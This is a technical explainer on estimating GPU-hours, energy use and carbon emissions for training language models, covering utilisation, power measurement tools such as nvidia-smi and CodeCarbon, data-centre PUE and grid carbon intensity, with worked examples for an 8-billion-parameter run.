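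The H100 also comes in more than one version. The 989 TFLOP/s peak is for the SXM version, which is made for large servers. The H100 NVL, which fits into an ordinary server slot, has a peak of about 836 TFLOP/s, so the example would take 399 GPU-hours on it at 40% utilisation. On the older A100, which has a peak of 312 TFLOP/s, it would take 1,068 GPU-hours at the same utilisation.

Even a simple test program may not reach a chip's advertised peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, cites an engineering handbook's figure of 794.5 TFLOP/s for the fastest matrix multiplication achievable on an H100. *LLMQ* reports about 270 TFLOP/s on an L40S, a server card rated at 362 TFLOP/s. On the RTX 4090, the same kind of test reached around 103% of the rating. Using 40% of the advertised peak therefore reflects better engineering on chips whose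 achievable speed is further below their rating.

### What utilisation to expect

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% utilisation in training, and some recent runs have done better. *Deep Ignorance* reports an average of 558 TFLOP/s per H100, or 56% of the peak. Doll and colleagues don't give a utilisation for the German medical run, but its size and duration imply about 49%, if they used the SXM version. At 40%, the rule would have predicted 304 GPU-hours for that run, which actually took 251.

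Other runs have reached only about half that utilisation. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes continued pretraining of two Qwen3 models on Turkish legal text, using H100s in a Spanish supercomputer. Median utilisation was between 20.3% and 20.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 18.7% for the 4-billion-parameter one. The Beam team reached 21% on B300s, a newer chip.

The share of a chip's peak speed that a training run uses depends partly on the size of the model. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian models, reports training all of them on four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, processed about 664,000 tokens per second, more than any of the others, but used only an eighth of the chips' peak speed because such a small model gives the chip too little arithmetic at each stage to keep it busy. Mid-sized models reached about 50% of peak speed, while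 the 6-billion-parameter model's 45,000 tokens per second imply about 41%.

Using more chips tends to lower utilisation because the chips have to exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the loss from one common type of exchange at roughly 10–15% on 64 GPUs, and warns that scattering a 512-GPU job around a cluster can make it two to three times slower. One phase of the Turkish training ran the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 GPUs, which may help explain its low utilisation.

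| Run | Utilisation | GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter example at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 56% | 241 |
| *Neurograf v1*, mid-sized models | about 50% | 270 |
| Doll and colleagues, 7B (calculated) | about 49% | 275 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, steady running | 21% | 642 |
| *Mecellem Models*, 4B | 18.7% | 721 |

All the hours in the table assume H100s with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s. For a model of this size on a single, well-configured server, it is reasonable to assume that a run achieves 40% of that peak. For many servers or an untested set-up, 20% is a safer assumption, and two of these five runs achieved close to 20%.

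Published figures measure different things. The Turkish medians leave out time spent saving the model and checking its progress, although customers pay for that time too. For Beam, slow running after restarts reduced average utilisation from 21% to 18%. Developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass, which can raise the work from six operations per parameter to eight. The Beam team excludes this repeated work from its count, as is usual, so repeating it lowers the reported utilisation.

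Another inconsistency arises from attention, and to avoid it the operation count and the utilisation have to be calculated with the same formula. Suppose a team has measured 40% utilisation on sequences of 8,192 tokens using the fuller formula, which counts attention operations. Combining that 40% with the simple rule, which leaves them out, gives 337 GPU-hours for the example, but the run would take 407.

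A short trial avoids most of these problems. *Neurograf v1* reports that speed stayed roughly constant through most of each run, so a few minutes of training after the speed settles should give a usable number of tokens per second. The 6-billion-parameter model processed 45,000 tokens per second on four chips. At that rate, 10 billion tokens would take 62 hours, or 247 GPU-hours. Scaling that up to 8 billion parameters gives 329 GPU-hours, close to the 337 from the formula.

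### Lower precision and more chips

The number format also affects speed. In *Low-resource domain adaptation while minimizing energy and hardware resource consumption*, Maina, Wolovick and Benotti (2025) continued the pretraining of BERT on questions that visually impaired people had asked about their photographs. They trained on 80% of the 32,842 questions, going through them five times. They compared ordinary 32-bit numbers with mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers wherever this is safe, on one and two A30 data-centre GPUs.

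On one GPU, mixed precision made training up to 3.9 times faster, with the greatest gain at the largest batch size. It also cut power draw by about half on average. If power draw falls by half at the largest batch size too, the same training would use about an eighth of the energy. There was no significant difference in accuracy.

The H100 example already includes most of this saving, because 989 TFLOP/s is the chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA rates it at 67 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the 16-bit peak, but a run would take half as long only if it could do all its arithmetic in that format at the same utilisation.

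With the better of two methods for sharing the work, the second GPU saved time but did not reduce GPU-hours. Two GPUs were at most twice as fast as one in 32-bit arithmetic, which at best leaves GPU-hours unchanged, and up to 1.8 times as fast in mixed precision, which raises them by at least 11%. The other method was generally slower than a single GPU in mixed precision, which more than doubles GPU-hours. Maina and colleagues tested one small model on one machine, and the ratios will differ elsewhere. Large models also may not fit on one GPU, in which case there is no single-GPU run to compare with.

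### Testing the rule on measured runs

If the rule is right, a given model on a given machine should use about the same energy for every token. *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eight datasets, using software energy readings corrected with a physical meter. Energy use followed the number of tokens processed much more closely than the number of examples or training steps.

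Padding can add a lot of computation. A GPU processes examples in batches, and the software fills the shorter ones with blank tokens to match the longest in the batch. The chip does the same arithmetic on blanks as on words. In SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the median example has 10 tokens, but the average length after padding is 40. The last column below shows Wang and colleagues' energy figures divided by their padded lengths.

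| Dataset | Median tokens | Average tokens after padding | kWh per 1,000 examples | kWh per billion padded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film-review sentences) | 10 | 40 | 0.00040 | 10.0 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 37 | 90 | 0.00080 | 8.9 |
| RTE (the same task, with less data) | 56 | 128 | 0.00109 | 8.5 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 128 | 128 | 0.00121 | 9.5 |
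| SQuAD v1 (questions about passages) | 159 | 336 | 0.00304 | 9.0 |

Energy per example varies more than sevenfold, but energy per billion padded tokens stays between 8.5 and 10 kWh, including for the three datasets not shown. Dividing by the median length instead would give 9.5 to 40 kWh per billion tokens. A planner who counts only the words in short, uneven examples could therefore underestimate the work severalfold. In pretraining, developers avoid padding by packing documents into full sequences.

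The rule also holds for model size. DistilBERT, which has half as many layers as BERT, used 0.481 kWh on MNLI, compared with 0.938 kWh for BERT.

Wang and colleagues also pretrained BERT from scratch on the same machine, using 368 kWh. That is the energy of about 400 fine-tuning runs on MNLI, which has 433,000 examples, or about 45,000 runs on RTE, which has 6,000 examples and took 0.008 kWh per run. The difference mostly reflects the size of the datasets, so there is no standard ratio between fine-tuning and pretraining energy. All the models were BERT or DistilBERT, and Wang and colleagues make no claims about larger ones.

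A run that uses fewer GPU-hours can use more energy. In one comparison, a million steps of pretraining took 270 hours on four GPUs, or 1,080 GPU-hours, and used 271 kWh. One GPU would need an estimated 673 hours and 420 kWh, based on a partial run. The single GPU would waste less time on coordination, but the rest of the machine would probably draw power for more than twice as long.

The rule can be hard to apply when a paper doesn't report token counts, as a study of much larger models shows. In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune 13 models on 29,078 medical questions, each on a single A40, a data-centre GPU from 2020. Energy use ranged from 0.069 kWh for Gemma 3 270M, which took under 13 minutes, to 2.752 kWh for Qwen3 14B, which took nearly eight hours. If all the models had processed the same number of tokens at the same utilisation, energy use would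 have been proportional to model size. Instead, energy use per billion parameters ranged from 0.13 kWh for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.43 kWh for Qwen3 0.6B.

Qwen3 8B used 1.986 kWh, almost twice the 1.072 kWh used by Llama 3.1 8B, although both models have 8 billion parameters. Their average power was similar, at about 347 watts for Qwen and 356 for Llama, so the difference came from training time, which was 5.7 hours for Qwen and 3.0 for Llama. Sudhi and colleagues allowed each model up to five passes through the data, but stopped training once its error on separate test questions had failed to improve at five checks in a row. Llama may have stopped sooner because it had less to gain from continuing, which would fit its accuracy rising by only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for Qwen. But they don't report how many steps or tokens either model went through, and Qwen may also have been slower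 per token. A budget for a run like this should allow for all five passes, even though training may stop earlier.

In *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues (2026) did control the number of steps. In federated training, several organisations train copies of a model on their own data and share only the changes, which a central server averages. Hospitals that can't pool patient records might use it. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated 50 participants on one GPU, using computer system logs as data. In each of 50 rounds, five participants trained a model with either 135 million or 360 million parameters for either 10 or 100 steps. The researchers ran all four combinations of model size and step count on each of three types of GPU.

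Raising the number of steps from 10 to 100 increased energy use six- to eightfold. The number of steps accounted for 84.8% to 91.2% of the variation in energy, depending on the GPU, and model size for less than 10%. These percentages depend heavily on the values tested, because the number of steps varied tenfold and the number of parameters only 2.7-fold. If energy were exactly proportional to parameters times tokens, the same calculation would attribute about 66% of the variation to steps and 20% to model size.

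Model size therefore mattered even less than the rule predicts. On the A40 with 100 steps, the larger model used only about a third more energy than the smaller one, although it had 2.7 times as many parameters. The likely reason is that neither model is big enough to keep a modern GPU busy, which was also the problem with the smallest Romanian model. The result is a poor guide to choosing between models of, say, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, where GPU utilisation should be more even and the amount of arithmetic should matter more.

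On two of the three GPU types Ribeiro and colleagues tested, 10 steps gave about the same accuracy as 100. On the third, the A100, accuracy was lower throughout for reasons they hadn't established, so the chips' efficiency can't be compared fairly. They ran each combination only once, so they can't separate small effects from chance, and they didn't measure the energy used to send updates between participants.

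## Measured power, rated power and software estimates

The 8-billion-parameter example needs 337 GPU-hours, and converting those into energy requires a figure for the watts per GPU. That figure can come from a meter at the wall socket, the sensor built into each GPU, the chip's rated power, or an average that someone else measured on similar hardware. Energy estimates for the same run on the same H100s can differ by a factor of three, largely because the figures cover different equipment.

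### What each figure covers

A wall meter records everything the server draws, including central processors, memory, fans and the losses in its power supplies. It leaves out network switches housed elsewhere and the building's cooling, and it can't separate one job from another on a shared machine. Cloud customers can't attach a wall meter. Many servers have a built-in controller that reports total power, and *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking the system administrator for its readings. The controller usually takes a reading only about every five minutes, which is enough for a steady training run.

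The power sensor on a GPU measures only that card, including its memory. Software reads the sensor through Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool or through NVML, the library underneath it. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a central processor in one package, the "instant" reading also includes the central processor and probably the memory, while the "average" reading covers only the GPU.

TDP covers only the GPU, and using it assumes the chip runs at its limit throughout. An average power figure taken from another paper covers whatever hardware the original researchers measured. For example, the 325 watts per V100 that Patterson and colleagues report includes a share of the host computer, network interface and fans, whereas the roughly 600 watts per H100 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* is for the GPU alone. Comparing those two numbers directly would greatly understate how much more power the newer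 systems draw.

### Rated and measured power

The energy figures in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* imply that each H100 averaged about 613 watts while training the smaller Olmo 3 base model and 647 watts while training the larger one. Using the 700-watt rating would have overestimated the GPUs' energy use by 8% to 14%, a small error for this kind of estimate.

Rated power is a much less reliable guide to energy use when GPUs spend time waiting. In the reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3, some GPUs generated answers while others trained on them. The training GPUs were idle about 75% of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts, so an estimate based on rated power would have been three to five times their actual energy use. Kocher and colleagues trained small image-recognition models on a single H100, which drew between 146 and 305 watts.

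A GPU can draw a lot of power at low utilisation, because moving data uses power even while the arithmetic units are idle. GPT-3 trained at about 20% of the V100's peak speed, yet Patterson and colleagues give an average of 330 watts per GPU, including the host, for a chip rated at 300 watts. If the 8-billion-parameter run reached 20% utilisation instead of 40%, it would be safer to assume that its energy use doubled along with its GPU-hours.

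### Where the GPU's sensor misleads

In *Part-Time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. They ran a program that switched each GPU between high and low power at controlled intervals, then worked out what period of activity each nvidia-smi reading covered. They also used an external meter that took 5,000 readings a second on the cards they could physically access. On the A100 and H100, a new nvidia-smi reading appeared every 100 milliseconds but averaged only 25 milliseconds of activity, so nvidia-smi missed 75% of the runtime. On the older V100 and P100, it missed half.

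This matters most for short programs and for work that repeats in time with the sensor. If a program's cycle lasts exactly 100 milliseconds, every reading can fall on the same part of the cycle. With a load like this on an A100, the standard deviation of the error across trials was up to 30%. Adding a few 25-millisecond pauses, so that the readings fell on different parts of the cycle, reduced this to under 5%. Yang and colleagues also ran nine ordinary programs on an A100 and an RTX 3090. Running each program once and accepting the tool's figures gave an average energy error of 39%. Repeating the programs, discarding the start-up period and correcting for the sensor's delay reduced it to 5%.

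A long training run should mostly avoid the problem. The example would take about 42 hours on eight H100s, and each sensor would produce about 1.5 million readings in that time. Training steps vary slightly in length, so the 25-millisecond windows would fall at different points in the step, and the average of the readings should come close to the true average power. A bias would remain if the steps somehow stayed synchronised with the sensor, and one could also appear if someone extrapolated from a few seconds of training.

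Averaging doesn't remove the sensor's calibration error. Nvidia's documentation gives the accuracy as plus or minus 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that the error was proportional to the power and usually within 5%, or 35 watts at 700 watts. The error comes from small differences in the component that measures the current, so a card that reads low does so for the whole run. Across eight cards, the errors may partly cancel out. Comparisons on a single card are more reliable, because its readings rise and fall almost exactly in line with the true power.

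Driver updates in 2023 added separate "average" and "instant" readings. On the H100, the default and average readings now cover the whole previous second, while the instant reading still covers 25 milliseconds in every 100. On the A100, every reading covers 25 milliseconds with any driver. On most other cards of the A100's generation, and on the RTX 4090, the default reading covered one second in drivers before version 530, a tenth of a second in version 530, and one second again in later versions. The same command can therefore measure different things in two papers, and few papers give the driver version. These tests ended in early 2024, so they don't cover newer chips such as the B300.

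A one-second average is fine for a training run but poor for a short test. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) compared graphics cards' own power readings with those of an external sensor taking 20,000 readings a second. For a program that ran for about two seconds on an RTX 4000 Ada, Nvidia's instant reading followed the power reasonably well but missed brief dips, while the averaged reading was useless for measuring the program's energy. On an AMD W7700, the card's own readings closely matched the external sensor's.

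Software can also collect readings too infrequently. Kocher and colleagues trained 500 image models on one H100 and compared nvidia-smi with a calibrated meter on the server's power supplies. For single passes through the data, which took about 12 seconds each, the correlation between the two was only 0.64. In 39% of the passes, their program collected ten readings or fewer when it should have collected more than a hundred. Reading the sensor directly through NVML raised the correlation to 0.99.

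Over complete training runs, nvidia-smi's energy readings also had a 0.99 correlation with the meter's, but they tended to be low. The median error was 8.3 watt-hours, or about 12%, on runs that used a median of 67 watt-hours. Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself, because the meter measured the whole server and the researchers had to subtract an estimated 811 watts for parts with no sensor. That estimate was several times the GPU's own power draw.

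### How CodeCarbon works

CodeCarbon is a free Python package that records energy use while a program runs. At regular intervals, 15 seconds by default, it reads GPU power through NVML and CPU power through Intel's RAPL interface, and multiplies each reading by the time elapsed. It then adds an estimate for memory, which in the version Kocher and colleagues describe is 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes installed, whether or not the program uses them. It can also apply a PUE and convert the energy into emissions using the carbon intensity of the local grid.

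According to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (Eimler, Erle and colleagues, 2026), when CodeCarbon can't read the hardware, it looks up the processor's TDP in a built-in table and assumes the processor draws half of that. If a CPU isn't in the table, it assumes 85 watts. CodeCarbon is most likely to fail to read the CPU on a shared server, because reading CPU power through RAPL usually requires administrator rights. Reading an Nvidia GPU doesn't, so the total then combines a measured figure for the GPU with a guess for the CPU.

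For large training runs, guessing the processor's power does little harm. Eight H100s at 600 watts each draw 4,800 watts, and an error of 100 watts in the processor's share is only about 2% of that. Assuming half of TDP for the GPUs would be far worse, because each H100 would count as 350 watts, about 42% below the measured average. Readers couldn't detect this error in a paper that reports only the final total.

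### Checks against external meters

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) is the broadest check of CodeCarbon. Fischer plugged a workstation with one RTX 4090 into a cheap energy meter and used a camera and software to read the display. The workstation ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, with three repetitions. CodeCarbon's estimates followed the differences between models but were consistently 20% to 30% too low, because it doesn't measure power-supply losses, fans and other components.

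Fischer also tested the simplest method, multiplying the running time by a fixed power rating. The estimates were up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones. The rating was 300 watts, taken from a web calculator, although Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts. Using Nvidia's rating would have reduced the error for the largest models, one of which drew 534 watts at the wall, but increased it for small models. All of these tests ran finished models, which load a GPU less evenly than training does.

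Kocher and colleagues did test training, on a server with four H100s, and found that CodeCarbon's estimate was 10.3% too low when one GPU was in use. That result looks better than Fischer's partly because two errors happened to nearly cancel out. CodeCarbon counted 750 watts for the server's 2,000 gigabytes of memory, which actually drew 12, and left out roughly 800 watts drawn by parts of the server it doesn't measure. On a server with less memory, the same software could underestimate by much more.

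When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, they took readings from plug-in meters and CodeCarbon every 15 seconds, then divided the metered total by the CodeCarbon total. They multiplied all their software readings by the average ratio, 1.059. The ratio averaged 1.09 for the machine with A100s and 1.05 for the one with RTX 8000s, and individual runs on the A100 machine ranged from 1.057 to 1.170.

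| Check | Hardware | Work | CodeCarbon compared with the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Servers with four RTX 8000s or four A100s | Fine-tuning BERT on one GPU | About 5% and 8% too low |
| Kocher and colleagues | Server with four H100s | Training image models on one GPU | 10.3% too low |
| Fischer | Workstation with one RTX 4090 | Running finished models | 20–30% too low |

The memory rule may also explain why the correction for BERT was so small. The RTX 8000 machine had 251 gigabytes of memory, for which the rule would add 94 watts, about a fifth of CodeCarbon's total reading during the longest fine-tuning run. If the memory's real power draw was much lower, the overestimate would have offset much of the power that CodeCarbon missed elsewhere. The 1.059 correction is therefore specific to two machines and one version of CodeCarbon, and someone with a different server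 would do better to run a short test with a meter than to reuse it.

### Web calculators and borrowed averages

Web calculators estimate emissions without taking measurements. The user enters the type of chip, the hours and the location, and the calculator uses typical values for the rest. In April 2021, Patterson and colleagues compared two calculators with their own figures, mostly based on power measurements at Google, for several large models. The ML Emissions Calculator's estimates ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times their figures and were 8% low on average. Green Algorithms' estimates ranged from 0.91 to 2.42 times their figures and were 48% high on average.

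Those ratios are for emissions, so they include errors in data-centre overhead and carbon intensity as well as power. The ML Emissions Calculator had by then adopted Google's measured averages for two types of TPU, which suggests that much of its remaining error came from sources other than power. Both calculators may have changed since, so the ranges don't show how accurate they are now.

Average power measured on other models works well as an estimate if those models ran on the same chip and did similar work. Patterson and colleagues thought that averaging several similar models was probably sufficient, and their measurements support this. The standard deviation in power between models was 11% for the P100 and 2% for the V100, although the V100 figure is based on two models, one of them GPT-3 in a Microsoft data centre.

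Using a power figure measured on a different chip is riskier. The 325 watts measured on V100s is 1.73 times the 188 watts per GPU that Strubell and colleagues derived for BERT from a Titan X. Gaps in nvidia-smi's sampling probably explain little of the difference, because Strubell and colleagues averaged readings over up to a day. The lower figure also affects a published estimate for BioBERT.

### Power used outside the GPU

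A GPU reading has to be scaled up to include the equipment around it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* multiplies measured GPU power by 1.74, a factor from the research group Epoch AI. In *GPUs account for about 40% of power usage in AI data centers* (2025), Epoch AI derives it in two steps:

Whole server ÷ its GPUs = 1.53

All computing equipment ÷ servers = 1.14

1.53 × 1.14 = 1.74

The first ratio covers central processors, connections between chips and other parts of the server, and comes from Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized system with 72 GPUs. The second adds network switches and management computers, and comes from Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of these systems. Both ratios are based on rated power at peak load for a newer generation of hardware than the H100. Multiplying an H100's measured average power by them assumes that the power used by the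 rest of the equipment stays in the same proportion to the power used by the GPUs.

Other servers suggest that the first ratio is reasonable. The DGX-2H servers on which Nvidia trained BERT were rated at 12 kilowatts for 16 GPUs of 450 watts each, a ratio of 1.67. In the server with four H100s that Kocher and colleagues measured, the parts without sensors drew about 811 watts, or 203 per GPU. If each GPU drew 600 watts, those parts would bring the ratio to 1.34 before counting the two central processors and the memory.

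Figures for whole data centres suggest a factor somewhat below 1.74. Epoch AI multiplies by a further 1.4 for cooling and other building overhead at peak load, which leaves GPUs with 41% of the total. Discussing a report by the International Energy Agency in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie puts the GPU share at 50% to 60% for very large data centres. With a PUE of 1.2, the value for the data centre where Olmo 3 was trained, that range would imply a factor between 1.39 and 1.67.

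A multiplier is least suitable for lightly loaded GPUs, because fans, processors and power supplies keep drawing power when a GPU is idle. For the Olmo 3 training GPUs that drew 130 to 220 watts, multiplying by 1.74 adds only 96 to 163 watts each, less than the 203 watts per GPU in the four-H100 server. Adding a fixed number of watts per GPU would be more realistic for these GPUs.

For the 8-billion-parameter example, 600 watts is a reasonable assumption, since the run would keep its GPUs busy with the same kind of training as the Olmo 3 base models:

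Energy at the GPUs: 337 GPU-hours × 600 W ÷ 1000 = 202 kWh

Energy for all computing equipment: 202 kWh × 1.74 = 352 kWh

The lower factors of 1.39 to 1.67 would give 281 to 337 kWh. The table shows how much the result depends on which power figure is used, before adding the building's energy overhead.

| Power figure | Equipment covered | Watts per GPU | Energy for 337 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
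| Half of TDP, CodeCarbon's fallback | GPUs | 350 | 118 kWh |
| Measured average | GPUs | 600 | 202 kWh |
| TDP | GPUs | 700 | 236 kWh |
| Measured average × 1.74 | GPUs, servers and network | 1,044 | 352 kWh |

Using TDP as the power draw of the whole server happens to work fairly well for the V100, which is rated at 300 watts and averaged 325 watts with its host included, but for the H100 it leaves out a third of the energy. The earlier estimate of 193 kWh for the German medical run had this flaw, because it used 700 watts per GPU and added only the data centre's overhead. Using 600 watts and the factor of 1.74 instead gives 288 kWh.

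The full factor of 1.74 applies only to readings that cover the GPU alone. A wall-meter reading already includes the rest of the server, so it needs only the factor of 1.14 for switches and management computers. Multiplying it by 1.74 would count the server's other parts twice and overstate the energy by about half.

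## Data centre overhead and the carbon intensity of electricity

The 352 kWh estimated for the 8-billion-parameter example covers only the computing equipment. Emissions are that figure multiplied by the data centre's PUE and the carbon intensity of its electricity. With the PUE of 1.58 and carbon intensity of 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour that Strubell and colleagues used in 2019, the run would emit 241 kg. With the values for the Texas data centre where researchers trained the Olmo 3 models, it would emit 140 kg.

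### What PUE covers

The overhead that PUE measures is mostly cooling, plus losses in transformers and backup batteries and small loads such as lighting. Fans and power supplies inside a server count as computing equipment, so PUE doesn't capture the energy they waste. An operator who fitted more efficient server fans would use less electricity but could have a higher PUE, because the computing equipment's share of the total would shrink.

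PUE also leaves out water. Cooling by evaporating water usually takes less electricity than mechanical cooling, so a site can lower its PUE by using more water. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the Olmo 3 site has a PUE of 1.2 and closed-loop cooling that consumes no water. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, consider PUE better suited to tracking one site over time or spotting trends in large samples than to comparing a few different sites.

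The average in that survey fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, as operators made cheap improvements such as separating hot air from cold. It has changed little since, reaching 1.52 in 2026. The 1.58 from 2018 is therefore still close to the industry average, but that average is the wrong one for a cloud run because it gives a company's old computer room the same weight as a huge new campus. Of the respondents, 27% work in data centres more than 15 years old. About three-quarters of the sites have no rack drawing 30 kilowatts or more, roughly what three eight-H100 servers can draw at full load. Weighting each site by its capacity lowers the 2026 average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

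The big cloud providers report lower figures still. The table applies each PUE to the example.

| Data centres | Period | PUE | Energy for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute survey average | 2018 | 1.58 | 556 kWh |
| Uptime Institute survey average | 2026 | 1.52 | 535 kWh |
| Uptime Institute average, weighted by capacity | 2026 | 1.36 | 479 kWh |
| Olmo 3 site, Texas | – | 1.2 | 422 kWh |
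| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 1.17 | 412 kWh |
| Amazon | 2025 | 1.14 | 401 kWh |
| Google, Council Bluffs, Iowa | Late 2020 | 1.11 | 391 kWh |
| Google, all large sites | 2025–26 | 1.09 | 384 kWh |

For a run at one of these three companies, using a PUE of 1.58 overstates the energy by 35% to 45%. Google's sites have been this efficient for years. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* now gives 1.09 for the Georgia site, compared with the 1.10 that Patterson and colleagues used. It gives 1.11 and 1.08 for two facilities at Council Bluffs.

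A company-wide average can still be wrong for a particular run. Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, had a PUE of 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third, when the weather was hotter. Microsoft reports 1.16 for the Americas and 1.28 for Asia Pacific, counting only fully owned data centres that have operated for at least a year. Smaller GPU providers often rent space in other companies' buildings and may publish nothing. For these providers, the public cloud average of 1.25 given in Amazon's *2025 year in review* is a better guess than 1.58, although Amazon cites it as a comparison that favours its own 1.14.

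### How to calculate a grid's carbon intensity

A grid's average carbon intensity is the total emissions of its power stations over some period, divided by the electricity they generated. Suppose coal plants emitting 1 kg per kilowatt-hour supply 10% of the electricity, gas plants emitting 0.4 kg supply 40%, and wind, solar and nuclear plants supply the rest with no direct emissions. The average is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.26 kg per kilowatt-hour. Some published figures also include emissions from mining, gas leaks and building the plants. Including these matters most on clean grids, where direct emissions are low.

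*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average carbon intensity of American electricity has fallen to 0.369 kg per kilowatt-hour. So the 0.433 kg (0.954 pounds) that Strubell and colleagues used is now about 17% too high as a national average.

Data centres are not evenly distributed across the country, however. Guidi and colleagues estimated the electricity sources of 403 very large American data centres between May 2024 and April 2025, and found a carbon intensity 52% above the national average. That would be about 0.56 kg per kilowatt-hour, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that fossil fuels supplied just under 60% of the electricity. If coal emits 1 kg per kilowatt-hour and gas 0.4 kg, coal would have to supply more than half of all the electricity to reach 0.56 kg, and it supplies about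 a sixth nationally. Data centres may use more carbon-intensive electricity than average, but 0.56 kg looks too high to use as a default for cloud runs.

Regional differences are large. Iowa's grid emitted 0.478 kg per kilowatt-hour in late 2020, while the Olmo 3 team used 0.332 kg for its site in Texas. The team obtained that figure from the data centre's operator and its electricity supplier, Austin Energy. A supplier's figure may describe the regional grid or only the power that the supplier owns and buys, so anyone requesting one should ask which it covers.

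The range is much wider between countries. Bahi and colleagues list 433 megawatt-hours and 24.7 tonnes, or 0.057 kg per kilowatt-hour, for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained in France, where nuclear plants generate most of the electricity. For GPT-3, which is almost the same size, they list 1,287 megawatt-hours and 552 tonnes, or 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour. GPT-3 used three times as much energy as BLOOM, but its emissions were 22 times as high, mostly because its electricity was more carbon-intensive.

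An annual average also doesn't show how carbon intensity changes over the day. Solar output stops at night, while Iowa's winds are strongest then. The annual figure may be close enough for a run that lasts several days, since it will span hours of both high and low carbon intensity, but a two-hour fine-tuning run could fall entirely within a high or low period.

### Average and marginal intensity

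A grid's average carbon intensity covers all of its electricity, but an extra computing job doesn't draw on every power station equally. Wind, solar and nuclear plants are usually already producing as much as they can, so when demand rises, a gas or coal plant burns more fuel. The emissions from one additional kilowatt-hour are the grid's marginal carbon intensity.

A grid that gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear and wind and 30% from gas at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour has an average intensity of 0.12 kg. If a gas plant meets any extra demand, the grid's marginal intensity is 0.4 kg. The example's 422 kWh would count as 51 kg using the average and 169 kg using the marginal figure. The marginal figure can also be lower than the average. On a sunny afternoon, a grid may have so much solar power that operators switch some panels off, and an extra kilowatt-hour then causes almost no emissions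 because it comes from panels that would otherwise have been idle.

Marginal intensity is better for decisions, such as whether to train in Texas or Sweden, because it estimates how the decision would change emissions. It works badly for dividing a grid's total emissions among its customers. If every customer on the grid above used the marginal figure of 0.4 kg, their reported emissions would add up to more than three times what the power stations emitted. Analysts also can't meter marginal intensity directly, so they have to model which plant would respond. A model of the next few minutes is little help in predicting the new power stations that companies may build if demand stays high.

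### Choosing a region and a start time

In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) used marginal intensity to estimate how much a cloud customer could cut emissions by choosing where and when to train. They recorded the GPU electricity used by 11 training jobs, which ranged from 20 minutes on one GPU to eight days on 256. They then calculated what each job would have emitted in 16 regions of Microsoft's cloud, nine in North America, six in Europe and one in Australia. The marginal intensity data came from WattTime, a non-profit, and covered 2020 at five-minute intervals.

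Emissions depended most on the region where a job ran. Pretraining a small version of BERT for 36 hours on eight V100s used 37.3 kWh at the GPUs and would have emitted 7 kg in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. Across all the jobs, the cleanest region averaged 200 grams per kilowatt-hour and the dirtiest 755. Within a region, emissions changed relatively little from month to month.

Dodge and colleagues also simulated two ways of changing when a job runs. Flexible Start picks the best start time within a set window, then runs the job without interruption. Pause and Resume stops the job when the electricity's carbon intensity is high and continues when it is lower. The savings below are averages over the year and all 16 regions.

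| Job | Length | Start up to 24 hours later | Pause, finish up to 24 hours later | Pause, take up to twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet 201, an image model | 0.4 hours | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning BERT | 6 hours | 14.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Pretraining BERT | 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| 6-billion-parameter model, first 13% of training | 192 hours | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

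A short job can fit entirely into the cleanest part of the day. An eight-day job runs through every part of the day whenever it starts, so only pausing it helps, if the customer can wait. The results also varied by region. In West US, where marginal intensity swung widely within a day, Flexible Start cut emissions by up to 80% on the shortest jobs.

The 8-billion-parameter example would take about 42 hours on eight H100s, so the 36-hour job is the nearest match. Delaying the start by up to a day might cut emissions by 3%, and stretching the run to three and a half days might cut them by 11%. Moving the job from the dirtiest region to the cleanest would cut them by about 73%. Someone adapting a model should therefore choose the region first, as long as the law allows the training data to go there. Hospitals, for example, may not be allowed to send patient records abroad.

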